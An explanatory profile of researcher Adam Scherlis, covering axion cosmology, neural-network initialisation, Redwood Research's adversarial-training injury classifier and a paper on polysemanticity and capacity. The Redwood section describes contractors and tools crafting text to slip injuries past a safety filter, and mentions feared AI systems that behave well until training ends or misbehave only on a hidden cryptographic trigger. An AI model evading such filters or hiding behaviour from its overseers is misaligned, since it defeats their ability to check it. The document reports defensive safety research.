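# Adam Scherlis: from theoretical physics to AI interpretability research

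## Who is Adam Scherlis, and what was the physics research about?

Adam Scherlis is a researcher who moved from theoretical physics to the study of neural networks, the systems behind modern artificial intelligence. Published papers place Scherlis at three institutions. *The Stochastic Axion Scenario*, by Peter Graham and Scherlis, gives the Stanford Institute for Theoretical Physics as the address in May 2018. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, a paper on why single neurons respond to several unrelated things, places Scherlis at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, by October 2022. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* places Scherlis at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group known for its open language models, by January 2025. That date comes from *Adam Scherlis*, a publication list in the CSAuthors database. Hugging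 Face, a site where researchers share models and data, has an undated profile, *Adam Scherlis*, that also lists EleutherAI as the organisation. The papers don't show when Scherlis joined or left each institution.

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of the connections between neurons. In *The Goldilocks zone*, Fort and Scherlis (2018) describe each possible setting of the parameters as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Even simple tasks need hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The height of each point is the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data, and training is a search for low points. Nobody chooses the final parameters by hand, and a list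 of them explains very little. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes, and how, from its parameters and internal activity.

### Education

The record of Scherlis's physics starts with an entry in Brown University's *Senior Theses* for "Triangulations, Polylogarithms and Grassmannian Cluster Algebras in Particle Physics", with Marcus Spradlin as adviser. Polylogarithms are functions that appear in calculations of how particles scatter off one another, and cluster algebras are algebraic structures that help to organise those calculations. The physics department's newsletter, Brown University (2015), lists Scherlis and Hojin Park as that year's winners of a prize for excellence in thesis preparation. Neither document links the Brown student to the later Stanford physicist, but the uncommon name and the shared field make a coincidence unlikely.

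Scherlis's papers list a Stanford address from 2018 to a revision dated February 2021. Whether Scherlis completed a doctorate there is undocumented. Graham and Scherlis thank the Mellam Graduate Fellowship for support without saying which of them held it. Graham had received a PhD in 2007, according to Stanford University, so the fellow was presumably Scherlis, which also hints at graduate study.

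### The stochastic axion

The axion is a hypothetical particle that physicists proposed to solve a puzzle about the strong nuclear force, the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The theory of that force, quantum chromodynamics or QCD, contains an angle, θ, which could take any value. Experiments find it indistinguishable from zero. If θ is a field that can change over time, and its energy is lowest at zero, then the field will settle there without anyone having to assume it. Ripples in the field are axions. Their properties depend on an energy scale called the decay constant, f. As the Particle Data Group (2026) notes in its review of axions, a very large f means very weak interactions with ordinary matter. It also means a very light particle, since the mass m is about (75 MeV)²/f. (Physicists quote masses and energies in electronvolts, eV; an MeV is a million of them and a GeV a billion.)

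Axions could also be the dark matter. In the early universe, rapid expansion acts like friction on the field and holds it at its starting angle, called the misalignment angle. (The term is unrelated to misalignment in AI.) Once the expansion slows enough, the field swings back and forth around zero, and the energy of the swing behaves like cold, slow-moving particles. A larger angle or a larger f produces more dark matter. If f is about 10^12 GeV, the angle must be of order 1 to give the observed amount. If f is near the Planck scale, about 10^18 GeV, where gravity becomes strong, the angle must be about 10^-4.

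If the starting angle is random, a value that small comes up about once in 30,000 tries. Physicists had therefore treated light axions as finely tuned, appealed to anthropic selection (observers could only arise in regions where the angle was small), or added new particles to the model. Yet light axions correspond to energy scales that theorists already have reasons to care about. The mass also determines which kind of experiment could find the particle. Graham had a practical interest in the answer. He helped propose CASPEr, which looks for axion dark matter through nuclear magnetic resonance, and was a member of the team behind DM Radio, which looks for axions with electromagnetic resonators.

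Graham and Scherlis argued that the simplest axion model needs neither tuning nor additions, provided that inflation was slow and very long. Inflation is the burst of near-exponential expansion that most cosmologists place at the start of the universe. Its expansion rate, the Hubble scale H, can be written as an energy, and physicists count its length in e-folds, each a stretch by a factor of about 2.7. While inflation lasts, two things happen to the axion field:

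- It rolls towards the minimum. With strong friction the rolling is slow, at a rate proportional to the distance still to go, so that left alone the field would decay exponentially to zero.
- It receives random kicks. Quantum fluctuations in the field stretch with the expansion until they are too large to oscillate, and then they freeze. Each e-fold shifts the local value of the field by about H/2π, up or down at random.

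Random kicks alone would make the field wander ever further, like a drunkard's walk, with a variance σ² that grows steadily at H³/(4π²) per unit of time. Rolling alone would shrink the variance. Put together, the rate of change of the variance is

dσ²/dt = H³/(4π²) − (2m²/3H)σ²

The first term is constant and the second grows with σ², so the variance climbs or falls until the two cancel. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the equilibrium:

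σ² = 3H⁴/(8π²m²)

A universe that begins with a large angle reaches the same spread as one that begins with a small angle, so the typical angle afterwards depends only on H and the properties of the axion. The decay constant f also cancels out, because the angle is the field value divided by f, and m times f is a known constant of QCD. The typical angle is therefore about (H/170 MeV)² for H well below 170 MeV.

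If H is 17 MeV, the ratio is one tenth and its square is 0.01, so a typical region of space emerges from inflation with an angle of about 0.01 radians. By the rough scaling in the paper's appendix, an axion with f of a few times 10^15 GeV, or a mass near 2 × 10^-9 eV, needs this angle to make up the dark matter. Inflation produces the angle, so no one has to choose it. A lower H would suit a lighter axion.

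Repeating this across the range, Graham and Scherlis found that the mechanism can supply the observed dark matter for masses from roughly 10^-4 eV down to about 10^-12 eV. It predicts a spread of angles because each region draws its own angle from the equilibrium distribution, and we can observe only one region. They therefore counted a combination of H and f as natural if the required angle fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles. "Natural" here refers to a fraction of actual regions of space, which is more concrete than its usual meaning in particle physics. For light axions, this criterion confines H to a band about a factor of ten wide. Above the band, most regions end up with too much dark matter, though anthropic selection could still rescue the model. Below it, the chance of getting enough dark matter falls off exponentially, and anthropic selection can't rescue the model.

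### The price of equilibrium

All of this requires inflation to last until the field's starting value no longer matters. That takes about 3H²/m² e-folds, where H is much larger than the axion's mass m. The paper's cases need between 10^20 and 10^40 e-folds, with around 10^32 for the example above, while standard cosmology needs only 50 or 60. The corresponding times are less extreme: a week for f = 10^13 GeV, a few centuries for the example, and several million years for f near the Planck scale.

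Graham and Scherlis argued that inflation can last that long if the energy of the inflaton, the field that drives inflation, hardly changes as the field moves. They pointed out that the relaxion, a proposed explanation for the small mass of the Higgs boson, already requires a similarly low H and even longer inflation. But the requirement is severe, since in the example the expansion rate may change by no more than about one part in 10^32 per e-fold, for long enough that the axion can keep up. A sceptic could fairly say that this moves the fine adjustment from the axion to the inflaton. The paper shows that the small angle follows if such an inflationary period occurred.

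The number of e-folds also has an upper limit. Past about 2π²M²/(3H²) e-folds, where M is the Planck scale, inflation becomes eternal, meaning that some regions never stop inflating. The volume of the universe is then infinite, and it is unclear how to define the fraction of regions with a given angle. For H = 17 MeV the limit is about 10^41 e-folds, well above the number in the example. There is also an upper limit on f, because of the axion's own energy. Regions where the field sits higher up its potential expand very slightly faster, and over a long enough period they outnumber the rest. For f above about 2 × 10^18 GeV this effect dominates, the field concentrates at the top of its potential instead of the bottom, and the model produces far too much dark matter.

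The random kicks also make the density of axions vary from place to place, but too little to conflict with observations. Variation that is independent of everything else (an isocurvature perturbation) would show up in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and observations limit it tightly. The mechanism stays within those limits because it works slowly. Only kicks from the last 60 or so e-folds differ from one part of the visible universe to another, and in the worked example each of those shifts the angle by about 10^-18, against an accumulated angle of 0.01. Graham and Scherlis put the predicted perturbations below the observational bounds for H up to about 1 TeV (a million MeV) when f is at least 10^10 GeV, and the low-H cases are far inside that range.

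Graham and Scherlis added a note to their paper reporting that an overlapping paper had appeared shortly after theirs and generally agreed with their results. That gives some reassurance about the calculation, but not about whether inflation really was that long or that slow, which the case for the stochastic axion still depends on.

### Higgs inflation and a first paper on neural networks

*On Preheating in Higgs Inflation* (2020), by Hamada, Kawana and Scherlis, is also about the early universe. In Higgs inflation, the Higgs field, which physicists already know exists, drives the expansion. To match observations, it needs an unusually strong coupling to the curvature of spacetime, usually a number ξ between 1,000 and 10,000. With a coupling this strong, when inflation ends, the field swings rapidly through zero and produces particles (the "preheating" of the title) with energies too high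 for the theory to be trusted.

Hamada and colleagues recast this as a problem of interactions that become too strong to calculate with. The interactions stay manageable only for ξ below roughly 300 to 470, which rules out the usual version. They then showed that adding one term to the equations, which unknown high-energy physics could well produce, keeps the interactions manageable and brings the particle energies down to around the limit. Adding a further term can bring the problem back. There are infinitely many such terms, and low-energy physics is not enough to determine which ones occur in nature. The paper therefore shows that the objection to Higgs inflation depends on physics that is still unknown, but it does not fully rescue the theory.

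By then Scherlis had published on neural networks. The Goldilocks paper came out in July 2018, two months after the axion paper. Its first author, Stanislav Fort, was also in Stanford's physics department. The paper is about why the standard ways of choosing a network's starting parameters work. These methods draw each parameter at random from a bell curve. Because the parameter space has very many dimensions, nearly all the starting points lie at almost the same distance from the origin, in a thin spherical shell. Fort and Scherlis measured the curvature of the loss at different distances, using random low-dimensional slices through the full space. They found a thick shell, the Goldilocks zone, in which the loss curves upwards in almost every random direction, as it does in a valley. The standard starting points lie within this zone.

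The theoretical part explains why nearly all random directions in the zone curve upwards even though only a slim majority of the principal curvatures (the curvatures along the loss surface's own natural axes) is positive. Fort and Scherlis used Wick's theorem, a standard tool of quantum field theory for averaging products of random quantities. A random direction mixes all the axes together, so its curvature has the same average as the principal curvatures, but its variance is smaller by a factor of half the number of dimensions. Even a slight upward bias is therefore enough to make nearly every random direction curve upwards.

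The zone also affected training in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. Training confined to a random slice reached good accuracy only if the slice overlapped the zone. On MNIST, training was faster when they picked the starting point with the most upward curvature out of several. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) credits Fort and Scherlis with discovering the zone and derives the excess of upward curvature mathematically for one class of networks. According to that analysis, the excess is strongest in networks whose initial predictions have low confidence.

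The Goldilocks paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2019. The next entries on Scherlis's page in dblp, an index of computer-science publications, are two 2022 papers with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

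## How did Scherlis come to Redwood Research, and what was the adversarial training project?

The earlier of those two papers, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, came out in May 2022. It lists Scherlis seventh of twelve authors, all at Redwood. It does not specify who did what, so Scherlis's part in the project is unknown.

Scherlis's physics papers still listed a Stanford address in February 2021, and the move to Redwood came within the next fifteen months. The window is probably shorter, since Redwood only began its AI safety research in mid-2021. Scherlis doesn't seem to have published reasons for the change, and the job title is also undocumented. Scherlis was already interested in neural networks, since the Goldilocks paper came out about three years before Redwood began its research.

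### Redwood Research in 2021 and 2022

Redwood grew out of an earlier project by Buck Shlegeris and others, who dropped it in mid-2021 to do experiments on AI safety. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, go through this history in some detail, and they are hard on themselves. (Ryan Greenblatt started at Redwood around December 2021.)

In October 2021 Redwood Research introduced itself online as a "longtermist" lab in Berkeley, meaning it gave great weight to the distant future. It had ten staff and worked on applied alignment, the practical side of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Nate Thomas, who had a PhD in physics, was chief executive, Shlegeris was chief technology officer, and Bill Zito was chief operating officer. Thomas sat on the board with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had proposed the adversarial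 training project.

The AI safety field was small. Shlegeris remembers it as consisting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he had worked on technical research that the institute had mostly given up on, and scattered academics and graduate students. The AI company Anthropic had just started, and Redwood competed with it for staff and hoped to become the obvious place for safety researchers to go. In December 2021, Redwood also brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive machine-learning training, mainly to help people who already cared about AI safety get jobs in the field.

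At first everyone at Redwood, perhaps six people, worked on adversarial training. The team grew for six months and then shrank to four. In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided that the project had gone well, a judgement that Shlegeris now calls premature, and split the research between adversarial training and interpretability. They took up interpretability partly because Anthropic's researchers had shared unpublished work on how language models compute, and partly because Shlegeris thought the subject suited his mathematical bent. Of Scherlis's two papers from 2022, one is on adversarial training and the other, the capacity paper, is on interpretability.

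Shlegeris and Greenblatt also have regrets about the interpretability work. They think Redwood spent too long looking for a single method that would explain everything. Shlegeris would now start with the simplest experiments that nobody had run and work up from there. He also thinks mathematical inventiveness, the strength he had wanted to use, was not the skill the research most needed.

### A filter for injuries

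Most experiments on AI safety at the time measured how well a system did on average. Ziegler and colleagues were interested in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. Ordinary training does little to prevent failures that never occur during training, and a dangerous failure might occur only on unusual inputs, or so rarely that no training run would include it. They worried most about a future system that works against its operators and behaves well until it detects that training is over.

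One response is adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make the model fail, train the model on them, and repeat the search on the improved model. People must be able to recognise a failure for this to work, but the method is meant for cases where they can't check every output once the system is in use.

The team wanted a test case simple enough for small models and non-expert contractors. Its system received three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and had to write a fourth in which no one was injured. The team chose injury arbitrarily as the thing to avoid. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a cut or a bruise. An injury from earlier in the story also counted if the new sentence revealed that it was worse than a reader would have expected.

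The system used two models. The generator, a version of EleutherAI's language model GPT-Neo that the team had trained further on fan fiction, proposed sentences. The classifier, a smaller model with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that a proposed sentence contained a new injury. If the estimate was above a cut-off, the system threw the sentence away and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

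A strict cut-off makes the filter safer, but it could also throw out the best sentences. To find out how strict they could be, the researchers paid contractors to compare pairs of completions. They then chose the strictest cut-off at which they could be confident that filtered sentences would win at least 48% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, where 50% means no loss of quality. At that cut-off, the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This rejected over half of the generator's proposals, but the contractors could barely tell the difference. A story can usually continue in many acceptable ways, so rejecting some of them does little harm to its quality. Ziegler and colleagues warned that quality may suffer more in other important tasks.

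The classifier first learned from 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled, about 10% of which contained injuries. The team then added examples from three kinds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to get an injury past the classifier.
- GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the handwritten passages to make 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote existing violent passages, with software that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. This gave another 4,904.

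Contractors also labelled all of these, because paraphrasing or rewriting could easily remove the injury from the text. Partway through the handwritten and tool-assisted rounds, the researchers retrained the classifier and then attacked the new version. In the tool-assisted round, the time needed for each adversarial example rose from 13 minutes to 22 after the retraining.

### What the tests found

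For the final evaluation, the researchers trained four classifiers. The baseline was trained only on ordinary story data, and each of the others added one more kind of attack to the training data. The researchers kept the total number of examples the same so that any improvement would come from the adversarial examples rather than extra data. They tested all four classifiers on 100,033 new passages, drawn without favouring violent ones. Of these, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury.

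Counting failures in a test with one sentence per scene would misstate the failure rate of the whole system, because it gives too little weight to scenes where the classifier rejects most sentences. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in ten of the sentences proposed for some violent scene. In real use, the generator keeps trying until a sentence is accepted, so the system always produces an output for that scene. In the test, it does so only a tenth of the time. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each passage by 1/p, where p is the share of sentences that the classifier accepts for that scene. They estimated p from 100 fresh completions.

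| Training data | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate | Comparisons won against unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only (baseline) | 2 | 0.0030% | 49.3% |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 | 0.0049% | 49.6% |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 0.0034% | 49.2% |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 0.0022% | 49.4% |

The baseline had already cut the rate of injuries about 800-fold, from 2.4% to 0.003%. The reliability on ordinary stories therefore came from an ordinary classifier with a very strict cut-off. If adversarial training added anything, the test was too small to detect it. The 95% confidence interval for the final classifier runs from zero to 0.0056% and is probably too narrow, according to the paper, because the sample could have missed a few rare failures. The labels were also uncertain at this level. All the misses came from four different passages, and the researchers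 considered only one of them clearly injurious.

Contractors with the rewriting software needed about twice as long to fool the final, adversarially trained classifier as to fool the baseline. This was a modest gain, since the researchers had hoped to make failures infeasible to find. The final classifier also resisted attacks aimed at the earlier ones, while attacks aimed at it worked almost as well on its predecessors. Its remaining weaknesses were therefore mostly old ones that training had failed to remove, not new ones it had created.

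Adversarial training also needs an input on which the model fails, and someone might know that a model is dangerous without being able to produce one. More attacks of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. The paper's example is a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic code computed from its input begins with 80 zeros. A researcher who inspected the model might spot the rule but be unable to construct an input that satisfies it. Ziegler and colleagues hoped for "relaxed" versions of adversarial training, in which other evidence of a likely failure would be enough.

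### Redwood's second thoughts

Redwood first announced these results in an upbeat blog post. In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, apologised for that post's tone in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which he published as dmz (2022). The project had fallen well short of its original goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training hadn't made them rarer, and blatant failures remained. A colleague using the rewriting software took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character unmistakably dies. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

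Follow-up tests also cast doubt on how much the classifier had learned from the attacks. Even at an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training, most of which did contain injuries. dmz suspected that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks and becoming more likely to reject passages that had them. If so, the doubling in attack time is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a different kind of attacker.

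The attack software was also less powerful than it had first seemed. In an informal trial, one contractor produced an adversarial example every 20 minutes with the word-replacement tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, a tenfold difference. A later comparison found that the tools made contractors about twice as fast. Ziegler expected a bigger advantage for blatant failures, which take many more substitutions to disguise, but the team hadn't measured that.

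Some of the problems came from how the team ran the project. It told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote passages where the injury was vague or implied, and the classifier had few blatant cases to learn from. The team also retrained the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round, which let contractors repeat tricks that had already worked. Ziegler thought these choices could explain the poor results, and so did not treat the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work.

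The task was a poor stand-in for the danger Redwood had in mind. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the scene, whereas the system Redwood feared would understand and cause harm anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a popular account of the project, distinguishes failing to understand the world from failing to grasp where the trainers meant to draw the line. An AI clever enough to be dangerous will probably avoid the first problem but might still have the second. A larger classifier would probably have improved Redwood's results without revealing much about the second problem. Ziegler would have preferred a task in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

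Shlegeris later judged the project more harshly, saying in the podcast that it went "kind of surprisingly badly" and that the paper has had little influence. He thinks Redwood should have assumed its first paper of this kind would be weak and started with something that took a month. He was not much involved in the original announcement, but he attributes its tone to the pressure to look strong while competing with Anthropic for staff. He says the most helpful critic was Karnofsky, who was on Redwood's board.

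By 2025 the general design of Redwood's filter had become more important than the paper. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen what users ask a language model and what it answers, to block harmful material. Shlegeris and Greenblatt see a close resemblance to Redwood's filter, but with a real definition of harm instead of an arbitrary one. Developers now get far more of their attack data from language models and less from contractors. Greenblatt's impression is that Anthropic got good results without elaborate attack software and so didn't need to build it. Those results support using separate classifiers as filters, but they don't settle how much Redwood's adversarial training contributed, because nobody in these accounts repeated the 2022 comparison. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether Redwood's paper had helped with the constitutional classifiers, and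 Perez replied that it hadn't had much influence on them. Greenblatt wishes Redwood had done some version of the classifier work itself in 2022 or 2023.

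## What did the polysemanticity and capacity paper show, and what was Scherlis's part?

A typical neuron in a large language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties of the input, or features. This makes the model harder to interpret, because researchers cannot read it one neuron at a time. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single recognisable feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

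One proposed cause is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at Anthropic, showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions by placing them along directions that are not at right angles. The features then interfere, so when one is present, the others seem slightly present too. This seldom does much harm if the features are sparse, meaning usually zero. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a network five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. As they became sparser, it kept more of them at overlapping angles.

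A month later, Scherlis and four co-authors (2022) asked in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* how the best network would divide its limited dimensions among the features. Scherlis, Kshitij Sachan and Buck Shlegeris were at Redwood, and Adam Jermyn was at the Flatiron Institute. The paper gives no affiliation for Joe Benton.

### Compressing data and computing with it

Anthropic's main toy model takes a long list of numbers, compresses it into a shorter one and tries to recover the original. Redwood's toy model has to calculate something instead. The correct answer is a weighted sum of squares,

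y = Σ v_i x_i²

where x_i is the value of feature i and v_i is its importance. With one neuron per feature this would be trivial, since each neuron could square its own feature. Redwood's network has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted mixture of features, and the network adds up the results. The model therefore tests how well a few polysemantic neurons can do the work of a larger number of monosemantic ones.

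The contrast is only partial, because Elhage and colleagues also got a small network to compute absolute values in superposition. Redwood's team chose squares because they make the problem solvable with pen and paper.

### Capacity as a budget

A network layer assigns each feature an embedding vector, W_i. The capacity of feature i is

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The numerator measures the length of the feature's own vector, and the denominator adds up its overlaps with every feature, itself included. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features share one dimension equally, with W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1, the numerator is 1 for each and the denominator is 1 + 1, so each has a capacity of 1/2.

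Elhage and colleagues had already used this quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show algebraically that the two definitions are identical. Redwood's contribution was to treat capacity as a budget, which requires that the capacities total no more than the number of dimensions, D.

Scherlis proved this bound. For each feature i, he listed its overlaps with all N features and rescaled the list to length 1, so C_i is the square of the i-th entry. Since the embedding vectors have only D dimensions, all these lists lie in a space of at most D dimensions. The i-th entry of any length-1 list in that space is at most the length of the projection onto the space of the unit vector along the i-th axis. The squared lengths of all N projections add up to the dimension of the space, so the capacities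 add up to at most D.

Scherlis also proposed an alternative definition. Under the original formula, two equally long vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane have capacities of 0.8 each. These add up to only 1.6, even though two dimensions are enough to tell two features apart. The alternative stretches the space until the vectors spread evenly in all directions, then takes each vector's squared length, which gives 1 for both features. By this measure, the capacities add up to D for almost every embedding, but they change more abruptly as the embedding changes. The two definitions agree whenever the original capacities add up to D, as they do at the optimum of Redwood's model. The paper leaves open which would be more useful for realistic networks.

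### Who gets a dimension

Jermyn, Sachan and Shlegeris developed the rule for dividing the budget, which is familiar from economics. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, capacity should move to the first. So at the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal benefit is above that level even with a full dimension, and it gets nothing if its marginal benefit is below that level even with no capacity. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that some embedding exists for every way of dividing the budget.

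Whether features share dimensions then depends on whether capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity is worth less than the last, it is best to spread capacity across features, but if each is worth more, it is best to give some features a whole dimension and the rest nothing.

Scherlis, Sachan and Shlegeris developed the quadratic model, in which the returns can be calculated exactly. They assumed that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and found the average loss to be

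L = (k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

Here n_i is the squared length of feature i's vector and k is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a feature's distribution are. The first term is the loss from giving features the wrong weight. The second is the loss from what the paper calls hallucinated correlations. When two features share neurons, the output depends on their product, which plays no part in the correct answer. Only the first term grows with k, so at high kurtosis, representing more features lowers the total loss despite some interference.

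After choosing the best length for each vector, the marginal benefit of capacity is

−∂L/∂C_i = 2 [(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]²

C_i appears only in the denominator, where it is multiplied by k − 3. If k is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i and returns diminish, so features can share dimensions. If k is below 3, returns increase and the D most important features get one dimension each. If k is exactly 3, the value for a bell curve, returns are constant. Sharing is then no better than other allocations, though it can be as good when features are equally important.

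Sparsity matters because it raises kurtosis. If a feature is nonzero with probability p and, when nonzero, is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). Sharing therefore becomes worthwhile once such features are nonzero less than 60% of the time, and a kurtosis of 9 corresponds to features that are nonzero 20% of the time.

### Six features in three dimensions

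Suppose the network has three dimensions, the kurtosis is 9, and five of six features have an importance of 1. If the sixth has importance V, the paper's general solution reduces to

C = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The other five split what is left.

| Importance of the sixth feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
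| 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

The sixth feature gets no capacity until its importance passes 5/14 (about 0.36), and it gets a full dimension once its importance reaches 20/11 (about 1.82). Higher kurtosis widens the range between these two values, as the lower limit falls towards 0 and the upper limit rises towards 2.5. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the range disappears, and the feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as its importance passes 1.

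Sachan ran the numerical calculations, which showed the same general pattern when the team replaced squaring with ReLU and GELU, two functions that real networks use. At low sparsity the capacity jumped from 0 to 1, and at higher sparsity it changed gradually.

Scherlis and colleagues compare the resulting map with the phase diagram of a physical system. The line of sudden jumps ends at a critical point, where the kurtosis is 3 and the importances are equal, and beyond it the change is continuous. Similarly, water boils abruptly at ordinary pressures, but above a critical pressure it changes gradually from liquid to gas. The researchers consider the likeness closer for the marginal benefit of capacity than for capacity itself, but the marginal benefit has kinks at the edges of the sharing region, unlike the smooth quantities in a typical transition of this kind. It is also unclear whether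 the model has any counterpart to critical exponents, the numbers that describe how a physical system behaves near its critical point. The contribution statement doesn't identify who thought of the comparison, so crediting it to Scherlis's years in physics would be a guess.

### The geometry of sharing

Scherlis's largest individual contribution was working out the geometry of "efficient" embeddings, which use all the available capacity. In every such embedding, the features fall into blocks. Each block has its own dimensions, at right angles to those of the other blocks, so features interfere only with others in their block. Within a block, the feature vectors spread evenly in all directions, and a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector.

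Six equally important features can fill three dimensions in more than one way. They could form three blocks, each with two features pointing in opposite directions along a line, or a single block spread through all three dimensions. Every feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both cases. With three blocks, some choice of axes lets each neuron mix only two features, but with a single block, neurons mix many features whatever the choice of axes. Two networks can therefore use capacity equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret.

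The capacities in a block must add up to its number of dimensions, so small blocks limit how a model can divide capacity among features. A large block allows any division, but the capacities then fix the relative lengths of all its vectors. This is not a drawback in Redwood's model, because its optimal vectors have those relative lengths anyway, and its shared features do form one large block. Anthropic's model often produces small blocks, and its features stay at a capacity close to 1/2 over a wide range of importance and sparsity. Scherlis and colleagues suggested that choosing the architecture might give some control over polysemanticity, but they tried this only in toy models.

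Benton proved that the required embeddings exist, including a single-block embedding for any division of the budget. Everyone except Benton worked on the exact solution of the quadratic model, and Scherlis, Jermyn and Sachan wrote the paper. Scherlis is the first author, but the allocation rule, probably the paper's best-known idea, is credited to the other three Redwood and Flatiron authors.

### What later researchers made of it

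The model leaves out much of what makes real networks hard to interpret. Its features are independent and known in advance, and its output is a single number. The theory identifies the best allocation but doesn't prove that training will reach it. The paper acknowledges that the theory also sets aside another source of polysemanticity. Even features at right angles to one another mix on the neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. Shi and colleagues add that capacity describes only geometry. It doesn't establish how accurately a later layer could recover a feature, or whether the network uses that feature.

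Much of the practical work since then has tried to undo superposition. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, including Jermyn, trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They found features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as specific as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the capacity paper for the idea that less important features share dimensions. That is only part of the result, since the least important features get no capacity at all.

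Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) took up the paper's question about how the computation itself works in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, which credits Scherlis and colleagues with quantifying the trade-off through capacity. They trained small networks on logical formulas and found that a network can assign each feature a particular set of neurons, called a code, and carry out the same logical operation on every neuron in the set. Codes can overlap a little without making the answer wrong. For some of these networks, the researchers could read the whole computation from the pattern of positive and negative weights, which they could not have done from a list of capacities.

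*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a setting closer to real language models than earlier tests, which had used features invented by the experimenters. The original layer had 8,192 sparsely active neurons and came from a network trained on ordinary text. A dense layer with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, learned to imitate it with a normalised error of 0.078, preserving most of its function.

However, sparse features don't guarantee sharing. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a simple function to each of 100 sparse features separately. The first network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but later work traced its advantage to an unintended extra term in the task. Without that term, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. Training with a higher power of the error, which penalizes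 large mistakes more, did produce sharing. Sharing does occur in Redwood's model under squared error, but that model has to produce only one sum. The kurtosis threshold of 3 is therefore a result about that model and may not hold for other tasks.

The geometric results have held up better. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that when toy networks use all their capacity, the features separate into independent subspaces and spread evenly within them, much as in Scherlis's blocks. They argue that sharing dimensions does more than save space. Days of the week might share dimensions because their cyclic order matters, and a method that splits them into seven unrelated features would lose that order.

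The most direct challenge, on the cause of polysemanticity, comes from *What Causes Polysemanticity?* by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), which shows that it can arise by accident even in a network with enough neurons for every feature. Before training, each feature happens to match one neuron slightly better than the others, and training strengthens that match. Two features can start with the same neuron. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of this, so about 32 pairs will share a neuron. Some pairs still share one after training because the two features can use opposite directions on it without increasing the loss.

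Doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of these accidental collisions, whereas in the capacity account, sharing has no benefit once every feature can have its own dimension. The accidental pairs leave some capacity unused, and Redwood's rule can't explain them because it describes the best allocation, not how training proceeds. But the experiments on incidental polysemanticity showed the network only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron in opposite directions never caused an error. Accidental sharing may be less common when features often appear together.

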